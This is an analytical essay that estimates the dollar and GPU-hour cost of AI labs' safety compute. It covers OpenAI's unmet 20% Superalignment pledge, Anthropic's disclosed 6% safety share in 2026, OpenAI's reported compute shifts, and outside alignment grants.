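If 10,000 H100-equivalents had served customers at these rates, and the 2025 rate had continued in the fourth year, they would have brought in about $1.16 billion over four years. 2,500 chips would have brought in $290 million. Both figures are about 30% higher than the cost of renting the chips at each year's rate.

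These are averages, so they don't show what another 10,000 chips would have earned. Many people use ChatGPT without paying, and extra chips might have gone mostly to them. OpenAI's revenue also included a share of Microsoft's sales of its models, which ran on chips outside this count. Friar believes that more computing in these years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. If so, the chips were worth a good deal for serving users, but Friar is a finance chief raising money for more chips, which gives her a strong incentive to believe this.

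The chips might instead have come from OpenAI's other research. Suppose research used half the fleet and its pace followed Gan's formula with an exponent of one half. In July 2023, moving 10,000 of the 25,000 research chips to alignment would have slowed other research by 23%. As the fleet grew, the slowdown from losing the same 10,000 chips would have fallen to 10% by the end of 2023, 2.6% by the end of 2024 and 0.6% by the end of 2025. Over the whole period, other research would have lost about 1.8 months, half of it in the first six months (all calculated).

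OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by $4 billion in 2024. If better models caused all of that growth, a 1.8-month delay that kept revenue behind for a year would have cost about $600 million in revenue. This crude estimate suggests that the lost research would have cost OpenAI less than the chips' rental price of $880 million to $1.05 billion.

The promise was hard to keep in its first year partly because the market price of 10,000 chips was highest then, and they made up a large share of the chips the company had for customers and research.

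### A fixed number of chips in a growing fleet

The next table shows how quickly the promised chips shrank as a share of OpenAI's computing, using the middle estimate for July 2023.

| Date | OpenAI's fleet in H100-equivalents | 10,000 chips as a share | 2,500 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 50,000 | 20% | 5% |
| December 2023 | 103,000 | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| December 2024 | 386,000 | 2.6% | 0.6% |
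| December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The fleet of December 2025 could have supplied all 350 million GPU-hours of the larger promise in a little over eight days, and the smaller one in about two. A company in this position has a strong incentive to wait. OpenAI could have given the team no compute for three and a half years and still delivered every promised hour in the last few weeks, with almost no effect on its other work.

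Computing power that arrives late may be just as useful for the research, because a team working in 2027 can study more capable models and use AI agents to run many more experiments than a small group of people could in 2023. But OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within four years because it thought superintelligence might arrive this decade. Results that arrive just before the deadline leave little time for checking them or applying them to the next model.

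The growth of the fleet also makes the broad wording of the 2024 letter much easier to satisfy. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used 3 million GPU-hours, nearly 1% of the larger promise. If a fifth of the December 2025 fleet ran models that OpenAI monitors, the monitoring described earlier would use 50 million GPU-hours a month and fulfill the entire promise in seven months. Neither the investigation nor the monitoring is the superintelligence research that OpenAI announced in 2023.

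### What the team received

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

They said the team got its computing through the same budget as everyone else, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could apply for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute. According to the sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team of the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

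The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. People whose requests were refused may also remember the refusals better than the approvals. But Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned on May 17, 2024. He wrote that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

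Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff revolted and brought Altman back. Sutskever then stopped working at the company, and the team lost the one person influential enough to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

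If that source is right, the main cause was probably the budget process. OpenAI made a four-year promise but allocated chips every quarter, so the team had to keep competing with products and other research whose need for computing was growing fast. A senior ally could help it get chips some of the time, but nobody had reserved its share in advance.

A more specific figure came out two years later, in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI based on internal documents. According to Tech Brew, the investigation reported that the team received only around 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. This fits the accounts Kahn gathered. Tech Brew doesn't say what date or total the percentage refers to. The date matters because 2% of OpenAI's chips in March 2024 would have been about three times as many as 2% in July 2023.

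OpenAI's public replies don't include a competing number. After Leike's posts, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote about the need to test each new model rigorously. Kahn's account of their reply contains nothing about the 20%. In its 2024 letter to the senators, OpenAI wrote that it still upheld the commitment, but only in the broad form that covers safety work across the company over "a multi-year period". Altman repeated this on social media.

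OpenAI's statement and the reports of a shortage can both be true. The team could have received 1% or 2% while other safety work used much more, and the company still had three years to deliver the rest. The letter does not address the complaint that OpenAI refused computing power to the team it had called its main bet on the problem.

The range of work that might count seems to have widened since then. Tech Brew reports that when The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

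### Pricing the shortfall

The team existed for 317 days, or about 7,600 hours, from the announcement to Leike's resignation. The table assumes the team received 1% to 2% of a fleet of 50,000 H100-equivalents and compares this with the compute it should have had by then under each schedule. The dollar figures use the middle H100 rate for late 2023, $3.00 per GPU-hour (all calculated).

| Schedule | GPU-hours due by May 17, 2024 | GPU-hours received | Shortfall | Value of the shortfall |
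|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 76 million | 4–8 million | 68–72 million | $205–217 million |
| 5% in every year | 19 million | 4–8 million | 11–15 million | $34–46 million |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 8 million | 4–8 million | 0–4 million | $0–11 million |

These amounts would halve if the July 2023 fleet were 25,000 and double if it were 100,000. If the 1% to 2% refers to the growing fleet instead, the team received about 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents on average, and the shortfall in the top row falls slightly, to between $183 million and $206 million. Counting each old chip as a whole chip would raise the shortfall, because an A100 supplies only a third of an H100-equivalent. Even if the team had received nothing, the shortfall in that row would be at most $228 million.

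In the bottom row, OpenAI had hardly fallen behind. One of Kahn's sources suggested a share of 1% to 2% in the first year as a possible schedule, and The New Yorker reportedly found the same share. An outsider therefore can't prove from the wording alone that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024. But this doesn't show that OpenAI was following such a plan. Nobody told the team about one, and dissolving the team three years before most of its computing was due would have been strange.

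OpenAI could have afforded the missing computing, though not without some sacrifice. Its whole fleet supplied about 755 million H100-equivalent hours over the team's lifetime, worth roughly $2.3 billion at the same $3 rate. The largest shortfall is 9% to 10% of that total, and the shortfall at 5% a year is about 2%. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's cloud spending for all of 2024 at $6.8 billion, so a $210 million shortfall would have equaled about 11 days of that spending.

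The sums were large compared with a smaller developer's spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. A fifth of OpenAI's fleet for one year, at $263 million, would have equalled about 60% of that.

The promised 20% would also have been a lot of compute for about 25 people. They would have had an average of 400 H100-equivalents each, worth $10.5 million a year, while a researcher's time, at $150 an hour, costs about $300,000 a year. At 1% to 2% of the fleet, each still had 20 to 40 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 to $1 million a year. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that a new team would have found good uses for ten or twenty times as much in its first months.

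The team could have used more computing than it received, since OpenAI refused its requests for more. One source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although it did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Nobody has published how many GPU-hours the team was refused. If the total was 10 million, OpenAI withheld about $30 million of computing that the team was ready to use. The rest of the $205 million to $217 million would have bought computing for projects that didn't yet exist. OpenAI would still have owed the team that computing if it had promised 20% in every year, but the immediate harm to research would have been smaller than the full price suggests.

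### How OpenAI could have made the promise checkable

OpenAI could have removed most of this uncertainty by promising a number of GPU-hours instead of a percentage. Under the middle estimate, that might have been at least 350 million H100-equivalent hours by July 2027, with at least 60 million each year. The total would have made clear what "secured" meant, and the yearly minimum would have prevented the company from leaving all of the computing until the end. OpenAI could still have left almost half of it for the fourth year, when an automated researcher might have been ready to use it.

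A number of hours might also have revealed less than a percentage with a known base, because competitors couldn't have used it to work out the size of the fleet. If OpenAI didn't want to publish the number, it could have given it to an outside auditor on the day of the announcement.

The company also needed to say which work counted and how much of it was already under way. For a promise about superintelligence, the work that counted might have included research on supervising and interpreting more capable models, but not product moderation or routine testing before release. A record of the GPU-hours spent on that work in the year before July 2023 would have let an auditor tell new research from relabelled old projects. If OpenAI had meant all safety work, it could have used the same method with a longer list of work and a higher baseline of GPU-hours.

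Quarterly reports could then have compared the hours teams requested, received and used. A target of 350 million hours, spread evenly, would have been about 22 million a quarter. By the New Yorker's figures, the Superalignment team was getting roughly 1 million to 2 million a quarter. An auditor would have seen the gap by October 2023, before the dispute between Altman and the board, and could have asked whether other teams were making up the difference.

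The reports would also have helped explain any shortfall by showing whether a team that got 2 million hours had asked for 22 million or only 2 million. If the team couldn't yet use its share, OpenAI could have lent the spare hours to other researchers and recorded them as a debt. As the fleet grew, repaying the same number of hours would have taken a much smaller share of it, so a fair loan might have required OpenAI to repay the same share of the fleet instead. For 10,000 H100-equivalents borrowed for a month in July 2023, OpenAI would then have had to repay about 349,000 for a month in December 2025.

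## What the safety shares disclosed in 2026 come to in dollars

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in one week of July, about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety work. If that share held for all of the first half of the year, the safety work cost the company about $360 million in compute. The same chips would probably have been worth between $0.5 billion and $1.1 billion in other uses (both calculated below). OpenAI has disclosed less, and the available information about its compute is about shifts from one use to another.

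### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a sample of how the company allocates its compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* dates the sample to July 13 to July 20, 2026. Safety work took about 6% of all research and development compute that week, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research.

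Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted computing as capability work if that computing advanced safety and capability equally.

This rule is looser than Dean and Larsen's, under which any benefit to capabilities makes a job capabilities work. Anthropic's rule, as Soni describes it, covers only projects that help safety and capabilities equally. A project that helped safety slightly more would presumably count entirely as safety. A project that used 100,000 GPU-hours and was 60% about safety would add 100,000 hours to the safety total under Anthropic's apparent rule, 60,000 under a proportional split, and none under Dean and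 Larsen's rule. So the 6% figure is lower than it would be if Anthropic had divided the tied projects between the two categories, but the true safety share could still be smaller.

The effect of the ties on the safety share depends on how much compute they accounted for. If they made up 10% of research and development compute, counting half of that as safety would raise the share from 6% to 11%.

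A single week is also a small sample, because the safety share depends on the total compute in use as well as on how much the safety teams use. If a training run that normally takes 30% of research compute stops for a week and its chips sit idle, the safety share of the compute in use rises from 6% to 8.6%, even though the safety teams have no more compute than before. Anthropic chose the week and measured the figures itself. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can track these figures, and it says the numbers would probably shift if AI companies agreed to slow down together.

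Compute is an imperfect measure of effort too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. As an example with assumed figures, if a company spent $6 billion on research compute and $3 billion on research staff, and safety made up 6% of the compute spending and 20% of the staff spending, safety would make up 10.7% of the combined budget.

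### Why 6% and 12% are not a range

Some press reports misread the figures. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg article by Ghaffary, reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The figures cover safety research and testing in general, and they are shares of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. The two percentages also have different bases, so the true share of Anthropic's computing doesn't lie between them.

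Mistakenly applying a safety share of 6% to 12% to all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026 would give $537 million to $1.07 billion, which is 1.5 to 3 times the estimate of about $360 million.

Anthropic reports separately on its monitoring of agents. In August, about 30,000 agents worked on its main internal platform at any one time, and a monitor screened each action before the agent carried it out. The monitor checked more than a billion decisions that month. Assuming 5,000 tokens per check and a price of $1 per million tokens, the screening would have cost about $5 million, or roughly 4% of a month's safety compute at the third-quarter rate estimated below.

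Soni, Mint, Infobae and Business Today all describe the 12% as safety's share within AI-driven research, and this section uses that reading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as the share of research and development compute that AI-driven research used.

On that reading, the two figures together limit how much compute the AI-driven research can have used. Let *a* be its share of all research and development compute, and *s* the safety share of everything else:

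6% = 12% × *a* + *s* × (1 − *a*)

Since *s* can't be negative, *a* can't be more than about half. The table applies this to $5.93 billion, the middle estimate of Anthropic's research and development compute for the first half of 2026. All other figures are calculated.

| AI-driven share of research and development compute | Safety compute inside AI-driven research | Safety share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
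| 10% | $71 million | 5.3% |
| 25% | $178 million | 4.0% |
| 50% | $356 million | 0% |

Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the AI-driven share of compute. The index measures work, which Anthropic assessed from Slack messages and other internal records, and a task that takes a person a week may need very little compute.

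The higher safety share in AI-driven research may have little to do with what Anthropic has its agents work on. If people still launch the largest training runs, those runs count toward the total used to calculate the 6% but not the total used for the 12%. Excluding them would raise the safety share even if agents and people split their time between safety and capabilities in the same way.

### From 6% to dollars

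Anthropic's prospectus gives its total spending on compute but not how much of it went to research and development. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use cost $5.93 billion, not counting up to $640 million for free access to Claude. Some internal use, such as a company lawyer drafting a contract with Claude, has nothing to do with AI research. If a quarter of the $5.93 billion went to such uses, research and development took about half of all compute.

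The table shows what 6% comes to under three assumptions. GPU-hours are in H100-equivalents. They are calculated as if Anthropic's fleet stayed at 1.19 million, Epoch AI's estimate for December 2025, and a dollar bought the same amount of computing in every use. All figures in the table are calculated except the $5.93 billion.

| What counts as research and development | Research and development compute, January to June 2026 | Safety work at 6% | GPU-hours | Share of all compute |
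|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all compute | $4.47 billion | $268 million | 155 million | 3.0% |
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | $356 million | 206 million | 4.0% |
| Everything except serving paying customers | $6.57 billion | $394 million | 228 million | 4.4% |

If the growing fleet averaged 1.5 times its December size, the middle row would become 308 million GPU-hours, at an average cost of $1.15 each instead of $1.73.

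The week Anthropic measured fell just after these six months, when its compute bill was rising fast. Safety work that week cost about $17 million at the second quarter's average spending, or about $30 million at the third quarter's (calculated, assuming research took the same two-thirds of compute). The actual cost was probably closer to the lower figure, because the week was in mid-July.

If the 6% share held until the end of September, safety compute cost $392 million in the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined. The total for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $750 million. An error of one percentage point in the share would change this total by about $125 million, so it would help to have more than one week of data.

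### What the chips could have earned

The $356 million is an accounting cost. A forgone-use estimate measures what the same 206 million GPU-hours would have been worth to Anthropic in their best other use.

Renting those hours at $2.40 each, the middle of the range for one-year H100 contracts in April 2026, would have cost $493 million, or $740 million if the fleet was 50% larger. That rate is well above what Anthropic paid on average, because it signed many of its contracts earlier and for longer terms.

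Anthropic was short of compute, so it might have sold its safety compute to customers instead. At the earlier average of about $5.50 in revenue per dollar of serving costs, that would have brought in $1.96 billion. But it would also have increased the compute for serving customers by 15%. Anthropic could hardly have sold that much more without lowering prices or turning to less eager customers, so the average is better treated as an upper limit.

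Estimates based on growth between quarters are lower. The safety compute would be worth $1.1 billion at the second quarter's rough ratio of added revenue to added compute spending, calculated earlier, and $450 million at the third quarter's.

The chips might also have gone to capabilities research. With Gan's exponent of one half, giving 6% of research compute to safety slows the remaining research by about 3%, or 5.5 days over six months. At the earlier estimate of $4.75 billion for a month's delay, those days cost $870 million. The figure ranges from $44 million to $2.8 billion under the lowest and highest assumptions used earlier for the exponent and the value of a lead.

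These methods share some of their data, so their rough agreement on a range of $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The range is still more plausible than either the accounting cost or the $1.96 billion figure. It is a gross cost, so it doesn't subtract any benefit to the company.

### OpenAI moved compute, but where did it go?

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI reportedly moved 5% to 10% of compute from training new models to safety. That figure is unconfirmed and is attributed to an interview that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave to MIT Technology Review in September.

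Even if the figure is right, it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, because a shift is the difference between two shares. A shift of 5 to 10 percentage points would bring OpenAI to between 7% and 12% if it had been using 2% of its compute for safety, and to between 15% and 20% if it had been using 10%. A company that had long used a large share of its compute for safety might have shifted none that summer and still have a higher share than one that did.

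The percentages may also be measured against different totals. If the 5% to 10% refers to all of OpenAI's compute, and research takes about half of that, the shift equals 10% to 20% of research and development compute. If it refers only to training compute, the shift is much smaller. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead can't be compared with either figure, because it is measured only against the inference being monitored.

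Data from August show that outsiders can learn little about safety from a lab's cutback in one kind of training. On August 7, OpenAI moved its Astra model into higher-security environments after finding preliminary evidence of critical hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the number allocated to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the fall.

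These three numbers are enough to work out the sizes of the two groups. If A is the original allocation for Astra-class models and B is the original allocation for the others, then 0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had about 25% of the GPUs in the analysed workloads before the change and about 11% afterwards. They lost GPUs equal to 15% of the original total. Almost 13 points of this went to other models, so the total fell by just over 2 points (all calculated).

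Most of the compute that Astra lost went to other models, and the figures don't show what those models were doing, though some may have been running safety experiments. The drop in Astra's allocation therefore doesn't show that OpenAI gave 15% of this compute to safety. The episode is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's sample, because a new security rule changed the use of about a seventh of the GPUs that OpenAI analysed in a single week.

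The security rule also affects the opportunity cost. If a company may not run its newest model on some of its chips, the opportunity cost of using them for safety work is the value of the best other job still allowed, not the value of training that model. The loss from delaying Astra comes from the restriction, and the company bears it whether or not safety researchers use the chips.

### Pricing a shift of 5% to 10%

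The dollar value of the unconfirmed shift depends on OpenAI's compute spending in 2026, which is uncertain. A low estimate is the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Running them for a year at $2.03 per GPU-hour, the estimated average for 2025, would cost $31 billion, which serves as a middle estimate. Doubling the fleet gives a high estimate of $62 billion.

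All figures in the table are calculated and assume the percentage applies to all of OpenAI's compute. They are given for both 30 days and a year because the length of the shift is unknown.

| Compute spending per year | GPU-hours moved in 30 days | Cost for 30 days | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 32–65 million | $66–132 million | $0.8–1.6 billion |
| $31 billion | 63–125 million | $127–255 million | $1.6–3.1 billion |
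| $62 billion | 125–251 million | $255–510 million | $3.1–6.2 billion |

If the percentage applied only to research, and research used half the fleet, every figure would be half as large. At the October 2026 rental rate of $2.75 an hour for an H100, the 30-day cost in the middle row rises to between $172 million and $345 million.

With the middle fleet, a shift at the bottom of the range would move as many GPU-hours in 30 days as 20 investigations like the one OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face break-in would use. That would be a large change, but nobody outside the company could tell from the percentage whether the chips went to new alignment research, to the monitors that OpenAI now requires, or to repairing the security of its research systems.

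Comparing figures from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would require the same details: the period, the total, how mixed work was counted, and whether the number is a level or a change. According to Business Today, Anthropic suggests that other developers regularly publish similar measurements and acknowledges that the industry has no standard method.

### What 20% or a third would cost

For scale, the table applies two larger shares to Anthropic's research and development compute in the first half of 2026. One is the 20% in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, and the other is the third of AI research budgets that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues urged in 2024 be spent on safety. The table uses the middle estimate of $5.93 billion and the December 2025 fleet. The last column uses Gan's exponent of one half and treats all the remaining research compute as capabilities research (all calculated).

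| Safety share | GPU-hours | Cost to Anthropic | Cost at $2.40 per GPU-hour | Extra delay over six months, compared with 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 206 million | $356 million | $493 million | – |
| 20% | 685 million | $1.19 billion | $1.64 billion | 14 days |
| One third | 1.14 billion | $1.98 billion | $2.74 billion | 29 days |

At $4.75 billion a month, the extra delays would cost $2.2 billion and $4.5 billion, about twice the extra rent in each case. With the low assumptions about the exponent and the value of a lead, the delays would cost only about $110 million and $240 million. Anthropic's average revenue from serving customers can't be used to estimate the cost at this scale, because moving a third of its research compute to customers would increase the compute for serving them by 83%, and there is no reason to think Anthropic could have sold that much more at the same prices.

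OpenAI pledged a fifth of all the compute it had secured, not just of its research compute. A fifth of all Anthropic's compute in those six months would have cost $1.79 billion, one and a half times the cost of a fifth of its research compute.

A third of a research budget may be larger still, since the budget also covers staff. Hindustan Times puts Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year at $693 million, which implies operating costs of about $17.0 billion. Subtracting the costs of serving customers, sales, marketing and partner fees leaves $11.4 billion for research, administration and everything else. If all of that were research, a third would be $3.8 billion. The figure for Anthropic therefore lies between $2.0 billion and $3.8 billion, and much of it would go to salaries.

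A developer that raised safety's share of its research compute from 6% to a third at once would probably run short of good experiments and people to check the results before it ran short of chips. A third of Anthropic's research compute for six months would be enough to repeat Chen and colleagues' two week-long experiments about 35,000 times. Even the 206 million GPU-hours at 6% would cover them about 6,400 times, so Anthropic's safety compute presumably goes mostly to work on much larger models. Raising the share gradually would cost less at first and let the developer see how much each increase achieves.

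### Grants to outside researchers

Developers also pay for safety research in cash. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a grant of $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The fund totals more than £27 million and typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million.

These sums are small next to the cost of compute inside the companies. At $2.75 per GPU-hour, $7.5 million would rent 2.7 million GPU-hours, slightly fewer than OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's December 2025 fleet supplied that many in 94 minutes. Anthropic's safety compute cost about $2 million a day in the first half of 2026, which equaled OpenAI's grant every four days and the whole fund in about 18 days (all calculated).

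But most of the fund's projects probably need researchers more than chips. Its subjects include computational complexity, game theory and cryptography, where a good result may require little more than time to think. At $150 an hour, the largest typical grant would pay for about 8,900 hours of work, or more than four years of one person's time. If spent entirely on H100s at $2.75 an hour, it would buy 487,000 GPU-hours, enough to repeat Gemma Scope 11 times. The smallest typical grant, about $67,000, would pay for just over half of Gemma Scope's GPU-hours or 11 weeks of a researcher's time.

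OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent groups can test ideas that don't fit any company's plans. If so, grants and internal compute pay for different kinds of research, and their combined dollar total is a poor measure of how much safety research a company supports.

A cash grant of $7.5 million costs OpenAI $7.5 million. Lending outside researchers 2.7 million GPU-hours would cost it about $300,000 to run the chips if they were otherwise idle, or the full value of the displaced work if customers or its own researchers were waiting for them. The Alignment Project already offers some of its projects access to computing, so a developer with spare chips could support it more cheaply with GPU-hours than with cash. But developers were short of chips in 2026, so a cash grant would often have cost them less.
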